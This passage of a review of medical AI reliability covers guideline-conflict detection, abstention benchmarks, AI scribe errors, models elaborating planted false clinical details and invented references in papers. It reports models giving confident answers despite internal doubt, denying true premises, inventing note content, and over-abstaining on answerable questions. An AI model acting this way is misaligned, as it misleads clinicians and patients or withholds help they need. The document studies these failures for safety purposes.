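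It found 2,594 conflicting pairs of rules. In 37 of them, both rules covered exactly the same patients. For example, one rule was to continue the drug in people on dialysis and the other was to stop it. In another 115, one rule covered a subgroup of the other's patients. The remaining 2,442, or 94% (the paper's abstract gives 90.6%), conflict only for patients who have two conditions at once. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetic kidney disease and another forbids it in people with symptoms of low blood pressure. Many doctors would read the second rule as an ordinary exception to the first, so the 37 direct contradictions are more worrying.

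On a test set of 226 pairs, the detector found 90% of the conflicts (F1 0.861) and GPT-5 found 19% (F1 0.298). The test favoured the detector, because Xie and Du drew the pairs from the detector's output before experts corrected them, and the labels follow the detector's definition of a conflict. GPT-5 may have missed some pairs because it treated a contraindication as an exception. The language model got about a fifth of the rules wrong. Most often it dropped a condition that appeared only in a heading, such as "Treatment for type 2 diabetes", which made the rule apply to everyone.

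*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) takes a simpler approach and lists known conflicts in advance. The system answers questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). In 2021 NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service, reversed its 2007 guideline and advised against graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. It also stopped recommending cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment. The German institute IQWiG interpreted a trial differently from NICE and reported a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy.

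ARCagent has a list of four disagreements between guidelines, with each guideline's position and the phrases that signal a question about the disagreement. For example, "Can I exercise with ME/CFS?" triggers the entry on exercise. If the retrieved passages come from sources on opposite sides, the software instructs the model to present both positions and name the sources.

ARCagent scored 95.3% on Chen's own set of 1,200 questions, compared with 91.1% for Grok-4.20, the model it runs on. On the questions about conflicts, it scored 92.5%, compared with 87.6% for Grok without documents and 90.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier variant, which retrieved passages without the full calibration, scored 86.2% on those questions, slightly below Grok.

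A small language model produced the scores that put ARCagent ahead. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 answers, ARCagent got 93.6 and Grok 94.1. The sample is too small to show that ARCagent is worse, but the result leaves little reason to think it's better overall. In Chen's showcase example, the text says that Grok failed to mention NICE's advice against graded exercise, but the Grok answer printed in the paper cites that advice. Grok did leave out the disagreement with IQWiG. A list of known conflicts can reliably supply such a disagreement, but only if someone has entered it.

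### Labelling versions

When sources are versions of a single document, a simple version label provides most of the improvement over ordinary search. Stuhlmann and colleagues gave each passage a version number and had the software discard every passage from the wrong version before searching. On 869 questions about software manuals, this filter reached 85.5% accuracy. A more elaborate system that stored the versions as a network scored 86.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both far outperformed ordinary search.

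A filter can't show when a limit changed if no document mentions the change. For such questions, their full system compares neighbouring versions in advance and stores the differences, which raised accuracy to as much as 94.4%. The order has to come from the documents' own version numbers, because dates can mislead. For example, the manual for Python 3.6.15 is newer than the one for 3.8.10.

Trial protocols would be a good place to try this. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, built a system that extracts the main facts from a protocol, including its version number and date. On 23 public protocols it scored 87.8%, against 62.6% for GPT-4o given each whole document. Much of that gap may come from the system's newer models, since an earlier build on models from GPT-4o's generation scored 69.6%. GPT-4o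 did better on eligibility criteria, where a kidney limit would appear, scoring 90.6% against 84.7%. In a separate experiment with 13 trial coordinators, the earlier build cut the median task time from 150 minutes to 90.

Babaeipour and colleagues did not test conflicting versions of a protocol. Their system read one protocol document per trial, and they leave amendments to future work. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it reads the document it is given, whether or not that document is the current version.

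Public registries keep their old versions. *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (Brandes, 2026) describes software that turns changes on ClinicalTrials.gov into records that others can cite and check. Each record contains the registry's own description of the change and a digital fingerprint that exposes any later tampering. In 100 breast cancer trials, the software found 73 changes to a trial's main outcome after the trial had finished collecting data on it. Of these, 63 were made when results were posted, which is when teams often tidy up such entries, and 10 were made at other times.

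Brandes also tried to have the software rate how serious each change was. Four reviewers checked the same 30 changes rated critical and agreed with the rating for 4, 5, 12 and 17 of them. The records therefore state only that a change fits a given definition. At first, even this was wrong for 9 of 13 records in one category. They listed a trial's reason for stopping as deleted because the software had not saved the later version and treated the gap as a deletion. Brandes found the error because each record includes the registry's own account of the change.

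The software would not have helped the coordinator in the tamoravine trial. Its five categories cover outcomes, enrolment numbers and reasons for stopping, so it would not have recorded a new kidney limit. A category for eligibility would be easy to add, but it would give the date someone edited the registry, while the ethics committee's approval on 2 June would still be in the hospital's own files.

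## What happens when the evidence is insufficient?

The coordinator in the tamoravine trial had a question that could be answered from the hospital's files. An assistant may lack good evidence on other questions for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different reply. The examples below again use the invented drug.

| Situation | Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No study exists | Is tamoravine safe in pregnancy? | "I found no studies in pregnant women, and the label says that none have been done." |
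| The studies are weak | Does 50 mg prevent relapse? | "It might, but the only study had eleven patients and no comparison group." |
| The search missed the studies | Does tamoravine interact with warfarin? | "The documents I retrieved don't cover this. Check the label's section on interactions." |
| The question rests on a false premise | Why did the regulator ban tamoravine? | "It didn't. The drug is still approved, but its label now gives a lower dose." |

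If a search finds nothing about pregnancy, an assistant can't always tell whether nobody has done a study or the search missed it. The assistant can truthfully report that it found nothing, but it needs another source, such as the label or a systematic review (a structured survey of all the studies on a question), before it says that no study exists.

### When a search misses the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

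Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted questions from three general-knowledge sets by this definition, after agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the text was insufficient, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, because they remembered the answer, guessed between two options or filled a small gap from memory. A rule to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. But the models also tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

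Models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text answered some of the questions.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft. The questions came from wiki pages created after March 2025, and the models were given a copy of the wiki from before then. A single search raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Joren's team, which counted abstentions on all questions, because Thakur's team counted them only on questions that the system couldn't answer. Retrieved text can also make it clear that the answer is missing. When asked about copper horse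 armor, Gemma 4 responded that the pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

Further searching undid some of the gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Perhaps having more related passages makes missing evidence harder to detect.

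Thakur and colleagues don't count a model's denial of a question's premise as abstention if the model has no evidence for it. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points of protection, but the item exists and gives 4. An assistant could make the same mistake with a drug that regulators approved after its training ended. Without retrieval, letting a model think before answering significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, mostly because denials of the premise replaced admissions of not knowing.

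### Do newer models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give it. The 20 models tested did well on questions with no known answer but struggled with the other kinds. On MediQ, a medical dataset, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

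Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, though they compared only two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning text often contained expressions of doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the internal states of such models indicate when a problem can't be solved, even though their answers don't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers, much as right-or-wrong grading does. An instruction describing when to abstain helped, with little loss of precision.

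Those models are now old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer ones on 194 multiple-choice questions taken from Arctic research papers. Every question included an option to abstain. The models saw each question in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. These are five of the models, with a last column calculated from the paper's other scores:

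| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer removed | Right when it answered, correct answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across the eight models. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to notice that the answer was missing, because they had to work without the papers. A model that hasn't learned a finding can't tell whether the correct option is there, so it should abstain in both cases. Astra seems to have abstained on the right questions, since it was nearly always right when it answered. Sol still got more questions right overall, about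 58% against Astra's 34%, so the better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, and some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

Models sometimes abstain even when the evidence is sufficient. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on satellite images, including 12 questions that the available evidence couldn't settle. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts at those 12. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of its attempts at recognition questions that had an answer, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

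### When the studies are weak

A model given the right studies still has to judge how much they establish. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that assesses evidence on health care. Each question compares two treatments and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with the first. A model can also answer "insufficient data" if the studies didn't cover the comparison, or "uncertain effect" if they did but the reviewers couldn't draw a conclusion.

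In one test, 24 models received the studies behind reviewers' conclusions and answered questions about them. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

The distinction matters for the question of whether COVID-19 infections are more common when school contacts of a case take daily tests and keep attending than when they isolate for ten days. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the ratio of infections with symptoms was 0.96 in the only trial. But the confidence interval ran from about 0.75 to 1.22, so the trial was compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more. The question also covered infections without symptoms, and many staff test results were missing. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect uncertain, and all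 24 models answered incorrectly.

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every individual study supported their answer, but on only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism. That is probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract often leaves out the flaws that would make a reviewer doubt the result.

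### When nobody published the studies

Suppose twenty teams test tamoravine for migraine and it doesn't work. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one trial will look positive by chance. If journals publish only that one, a system that reads every published paper can cite the trial accurately and still mislead the reader about whether the drug works.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures this distortion with the *null result gap*, the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when others repeat the work. Chauhan puts the gap for psychology at 56 percentage points, assuming that 92% of hypotheses are presented as successful and using the 36% that held up in a project that repeated 100 studies. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points.

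Chauhan argues that AI scientist systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and grade the results, could amplify the distortion at each stage. The multipliers are 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for grading, or 2.18 combined, but they are informed guesses, not measurements of a working system. The retrieval figure also draws partly on evidence that journals publish strong results more often than null ones. The null result gap already includes that effect, so the calculation seems to count it twice.

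The paper describes four ways such a system could fail:

| Failure mode | What happens | Argued or measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rediscovery | A system proposes a disproved idea as a promising new one | Argued. A large study found little support for ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use, but the system that revives it is hypothetical |
| Ghost evidence accumulation | Systems relying on the same biased papers cite one another, and their agreement looks independent | Argued. Chauhan points to invented references in conference papers, which are a different fault |
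| Replication laundering | One system's claim reappears in another's output as a confirmation | Argued only, as Chauhan acknowledges |
| Confidence miscalibration | A system is confident about claims that nobody has replicated | A related fault is measured: chatbots endorse retracted papers. Chauhan doesn't compare any system's confidence with replication rates |

The basic concern is still sound, because no prompt can recover a trial that nobody recorded. Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search. Trial registries already help, since they can list a trial before it has results.

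### How much a convincing result is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, offer a formula for how much a convincing result should change a reader's mind. It is Bayes's theorem:

odds that a claim is true, after seeing the result = odds before × (chance of a convincing result if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Some software reconstructs what people saw from their brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones. Looking realistic then multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only about 1.06. A better test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, passing multiplies those odds by 90. Fluent scientific prose is also weak evidence that a claim is supported, because a model can write it with or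 without evidence.

Repeated attempts also weaken a result. In the paper's main example, a false claim has a 2% chance of looking convincing on one attempt and a true claim has a 90% chance, so success on a single attempt multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 45. If someone makes twenty attempts and reports the best, a false claim has a 33% chance of producing a convincing result, and the multiplier falls to 2.7. A claim that started with a 10% chance of being true would rise to 83% after success on a single attempt, but only to 23% after the best of twenty.

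"Phantom evidence" is the gap between the weight a reader gives a result and its real weight. In the example, the reader thinks a false claim had a one-in-a-million chance of looking this good, and so overestimates the multiplier more than 300,000-fold. Most of that overestimate comes from the untested assumption about what the reader believes. Few reviewers would treat a polished paragraph as a one-in-a-million event. The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent, but twenty drafts from one model probably share many of the same errors. It also keeps a true claim's chance of looking this good at 90% however many attempts there are, although repetition would help true claims too.

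The case for checking claims against reality doesn't depend on those assumptions. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often a result looks convincing when the claim is false. For a cited sentence, that means using a check that an unsupported sentence would probably fail, such as reading the source.

### The cost of abstaining

A system that always abstains never makes a false claim, but it's useless. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a cautious prompt on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt instructed them to list the available and missing evidence, decide whether they had enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if they didn't. Across 1,200 pairs of answers, the share that a model judge rated unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. But on cases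 with complete information, the share of correct diagnoses also fell, from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's accuracy on these cases barely changed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58 percentage points.

The safety gain is less certain than the loss. With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the reduction was only 13 points. Doctors who reviewed a sample found that the first judge caught every unsafe answer but also flagged 45% of the safe ones. The prompt did have one clearly useful effect. Models asked for missing information in 64% of answers, up from 11%. Unlike a refusal, a question such as "What is the patient's kidney function?" can lead to a safe answer.

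Doctors often can't wait for better evidence, because withholding treatment is also a decision. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used this reference work to grade plans that nine primary care doctors wrote for 200 invented cases. After the doctors saw AI recommendations, the share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, largely because they left out fewer necessary steps. An assistant that gave no recommendations would not have prevented those omissions. The study measured agreement with guidance, not whether patients would have recovered.

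### Stating how certain the evidence is

An assistant can give an answer and say how far to trust it. Cochrane's reviewers use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In one review reproduced by Polzak and colleagues, two doses of a cholera vaccine reduced cases by 37% after one year, with high certainty, and by 64% after two years, with moderate certainty. The larger effect has the lower rating, perhaps because the two trials behind it found different reductions, 76% and 45%.

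For tamoravine, an assistant could write: "Very-low-certainty evidence from one study of eleven patients suggests that 50 mg may prevent relapse. The study had no comparison group, so the patients might have done as well without the drug." A doctor could still prescribe the drug, but she would know to watch the patient closely and to reconsider if a better trial appeared. If the sources settle only part of a question, the assistant can answer that part and decline the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests this skill.

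Many tests don't reward this kind of answer. MedEvidence, for example, counts "may reduce" as "lower", so a model gets no credit for the right degree of caution. Models may also assign the wrong grade. When Polzak and colleagues told models to grade each study before answering, DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%, and the models still did worse on low-certainty evidence. When a published review has already graded the evidence, the assistant is safer copying that grade and citing the review so the reader can check it.

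## How do unsupported claims enter clinical records and advice?

A medical note's source is the conversation it records. If the note states that the doctor ordered a blood test but nobody mentioned one, that statement is unsupported, just like a claim that doesn't appear in the paper it cites. Unlike with a paper, though, nobody can check the conversation later unless someone kept a recording.

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Suppose a doctor uses one while seeing a patient who takes 50 mg of tamoravine, the invented drug from earlier. The patient says penicillin gives her a rash. The doctor examines her in silence for a minute, then lowers her tamoravine dose to 25 mg. Errors can enter the record at four steps.

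| Step | What could go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes the speech | It hears "fifteen" for "fifty", or writes a sentence during the silence | The doctor or patient, from memory, or anyone with the recording |
| A model drafts the note from the transcript | It adds a blood test that nobody ordered, or leaves out the penicillin rash | The doctor, from memory or by reading the transcript |
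| The doctor signs the note | The doctor misses the error, which becomes part of the record | The patient, if she reads the note |
| Another program summarises the record | It repeats the error, or adds one of its own, such as "no known drug allergies" | A later doctor who asks the patient again. Opening the old note exposes only the errors that the summary added |

### Transcripts of things nobody said

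Much of the research on invented speech concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes an answer, but it also takes audio as input. When the audio contains no speech, Whisper may write a likely sentence anyway.

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses,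 which is a concern for consultations that include a silent examination.

Later versions of Whisper still write text when nobody is speaking. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model on their own test set, and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The two rates probably differ because the tests used different sounds, and neither measures how often a clinic's transcripts contain invented speech. Much of the invented text is harmless, such as repeated acknowledgements or phrases that sound like subtitles. An invented symptom would be worse, because the model that drafts the note has only the transcript and can't check the symptom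 against the recording.

Doctors also report ordinary mishearings. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) interviewed Nihal Haque, a geriatrician whose scribe recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and a patient who had two drinks a week as not drinking at all. Haque corrected both errors. Some doctors try to prevent such errors by repeating key details aloud, spelling out drug names, or giving both the brand and generic names.

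### Errors in the draft note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made the most detailed count of errors in the next step. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly using GPT-4 to write the notes. The main set of transcripts came from mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

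| | Sentences affected | Share of sentences checked | Major | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 in the notes | 84 (44%) | 19 |
| Omitted | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 in the transcripts | 286 (17%) | 64 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's totals. An invention is more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. A doctor who reads the draft looking for false sentences won't find these omissions.

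About 30% of the invented statements were negations, which contradicted what someone had said. Major inventions were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

The 1.47% figure is an average over 18 setups with widely varying results. One setup, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, produced 54 of the 191 inventions. One of the best produced three in 25 notes, with no major omissions. Asgari's team also seems to have improved its instructions using the same consultations on which it measured the results, so the best setup might do worse on new consultations. All the authors worked for Tortus, a company whose product writes clinical notes. The model started from finished transcripts, so the count doesn't include mishearings.

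Rates elsewhere are often higher. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, reports hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6% in medical summaries. It also describes a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

People make these mistakes too, so it is fairer to compare a scribe with a doctor than with a perfect note. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions in each note written by a person. The setup with three inventions in 25 notes also had 54 minor omissions, or about two per note, so it did better on both measures. But different reviewers assessed the two sets of notes, and some human omissions may be deliberate, since a good note leaves things out. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes, which contained slightly more inventions and fewer omissions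 than the model's. On this evidence, a well-tuned scribe may be about as accurate as a doctor.

### Ontario's audit of 20 scribes

AI scribes on the market may not be well tuned. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 of them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, had sent every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes.

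All 20 systems made mistakes. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test, or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures are shares of systems, so "12 of 20" doesn't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Each vendor was tested on only two recordings, too few to give a reliable error rate. The results may also make the systems look better than they are, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing prevented them from running a recording several times and sending the best result.

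The way vendors were scored is more troubling than their systems' errors. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy, so one could have scored zero on accuracy and still been approved. The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Doctors objected to the audit. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped build a scribe, told Glauser that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have improved a lot since. He is probably right, though nobody seems to have repeated the test on current versions. Li also pointed out that doctors are responsible for checking every note, as they were when they dictated their notes. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, similarly said that doctors make the final decisions, according to the news channel CP24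 (2026).

The doctor is responsible for the note. Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to review the draft, but the approved AI scribes didn't have to include a step for doctors to confirm in the software that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring vendors to add that step. It would record who accepted the note, but not how carefully they read it. England has put more of the responsibility on vendors. Since April 2025, its health service has told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes whose makers have registered them as medical devices.

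### After the signature

Once the doctor signs the note, it becomes a source for other documents. If the note left out the penicillin rash, a program can summarise the record accurately and still omit the rash. A test that compares the summary with the record would not detect the omission.

Summaries can also introduce errors. The medical news site MDedge reports that Mendel, a clinical AI company, found at least one type of hallucination in almost every record summary by GPT-4o or Llama 3. Mendel's cofounder Wael Salloum described summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. Mendel has a commercial interest in the problem, and the models are old.

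*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared notes written by physicians and by a model for handing patients from one team to the next. Raters gave the physicians' notes full marks for correctness in 136 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes in 98 of 150. For patient safety, the physicians' notes averaged 4.50 out of 5 and the model's averaged 4.06. The difference is modest, but the next team often reads the handoff note first.

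A false entry of "no known drug allergies" is an especially bad error to copy. A doctor who reads it has no reason to search the older notes, and each document that repeats it looks like further confirmation. The patient can correct it if asked, but she may be unconscious when she needs treatment.

### What models do with a false detail

Doctors increasingly give case details to a chatbot and ask for advice, so a false statement in a record can become part of the question. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false details. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or medical condition. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail.

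The six models did this in 66% of answers on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. (The abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but that can't include the results with this prompt, since 23% is below the range.) Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

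An overlapping team, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), repeated the test on the newer GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, they found that it adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. A warning prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently identify most of the invented details as doubtful, but by default it accepted what the user wrote.

A warning is easy to add, so developers of clinical tools should probably include one. It could do harm if it also makes a model treat real but rare findings as suspect, much as the cautious prompt in Afrasyab's study made models miss diagnoses. A warning is also better suited to catching made-up tests and diseases than the errors that scribes make. A model can flag an unfamiliar blood test, but it can't detect that a note gives a patient's dose as 15 mg instead of 50, or gets her penicillin allergy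 wrong, because the false version is just as plausible as the true one.

### Advice to doctors and patients

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) built NOHARM, the largest recent test of clinical advice, from real messages in which doctors at Stanford asked specialists for help. They rewrote 100 cases to protect the patients and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take. Three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. An answer had potential for severe harm if it recommended or left out an action and all three physicians considered that choice severely harmful.

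Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, as with the draft notes. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the systems.

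The higher rates may overstate the danger. The automated grader often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. On the other hand, the team added missing details to some cases, which made them easier than real ones. The test also didn't assess citations, so a system could give safe advice with a worthless reference, or unsafe advice with a sound one.

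Wu's team then ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. AI help improved the plans, but physicians often left out the model's good recommendations and still scored below the best models working alone. If they had adopted every useful suggestion from GPT-5.4, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. The comparison may favour the models somewhat, because the original list of possible actions came from eight language models and could have missed good ideas that only a doctor had.

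Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google, who ran the study of nine doctors mentioned earlier, report a much lower rate of dangerous advice for the company's own Gemini models. They found major deviations from guidance in under 1% of answers. They count only contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses and missed signs of a life-threatening illness as major, which is a narrower definition than NOHARM's, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Among the nine doctors' 200 plans, major deviations fell from four (2%) to two (1%) with AI help, a difference that could easily be chance.

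Giving a model the right documents helps with narrower tasks as well. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a test in which a model checked 213 prescriptions for problems. Without reference material, the model raised 101 concerns, of which 42 were hallucinations, including wrong dosing advice and drug interactions that the package insert doesn't mention. With reference material, it raised 94 concerns, of which 10 were hallucinations. A pharmacist could work with the second set of warnings, but about two in five of the first set would waste her time or mislead her.

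Patients who ask a chatbot at home have no pharmacist to check the answer. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites research showing that the usual medical benchmarks contain too few questions of the kind patients ask, so good scores may not carry over to those questions.

### Benefits, and what happens to patients

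Nearly all of these figures come from tests with mock consultations, simulated recordings, or written cases. They measure errors that could hurt someone, not how many people were hurt.

The evidence of benefit comes from real clinics, but most of it concerns doctors. A study at five American hospitals, published in JAMA in 2026, tracked AI scribes for more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that doctors spent 16 fewer minutes a day (10%) on documentation and saw half a patient more per week. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) adds that time spent on records after hours didn't change significantly, and that the study didn't assess the quality of the notes or the effect on patients. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day would save one minute per patient, which a careful check of every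 note could use up.

Doctors may value scribes more for the relief they bring than for the time they save. Glauser cites a study of 263 physicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Haque told her that he can now look at his patients instead of his laptop.

The best evidence here on patients' health concerns an AI system that advises primary care doctors. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe two studies of essentially the same system. In the first, a quality-improvement project, doctors who used it made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. In the second, a randomised trial, the system again improved notes and treatment plans, but the trial found no statistically significant fall in the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. That outcome is closer to what patients care about than any benchmark score, but two weeks is too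 short to reveal some harms. For example, if a record omits a penicillin allergy, the omission won't harm the patient until someone prescribes penicillin, which may be years later.

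## How do invented references get into published papers?

Invented references get into published papers even though co-authors, preprint moderators, editors and peer reviewers can all read a paper before publication. Sometimes authors miss them despite looking for them. Readers can still check the reference list after publication.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, had a chatbot polish a commentary he was preparing for a journal. He knew chatbots invent references, so he checked all of his. The journal's editor then questioned one, which turned out to be a nonexistent work that the chatbot had added. Topaz described the episode to the Chinese reporter Lin Zichen (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("AI brings on a crisis in biomedical research").

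A paper in the *International Dental Journal* contained a similar error. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac of a citation crediting him with a work he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors said they had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified its suggestions, but that a corrupted one got into the draft by accident. The journal corrected the error in March 2026.

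Both sets of authors had checked their references. But if a model keeps suggesting or editing text after the check, the journal may receive a different list from the one they checked.

### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues, whose findings on invented author names came up earlier, have made the largest estimate of how common this is. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because the work may be in an obscure journal or the software may have misread its title. The team therefore didn't try to judge individual references. Their method has five steps:

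1. Extract 111 million references from 2.5 million papers posted or published since 2020.
2. Search for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of them.
3. Have a language model remove references to non-academic sources and clean up garbled titles, then search again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
4. Look for the rest in Google Scholar.
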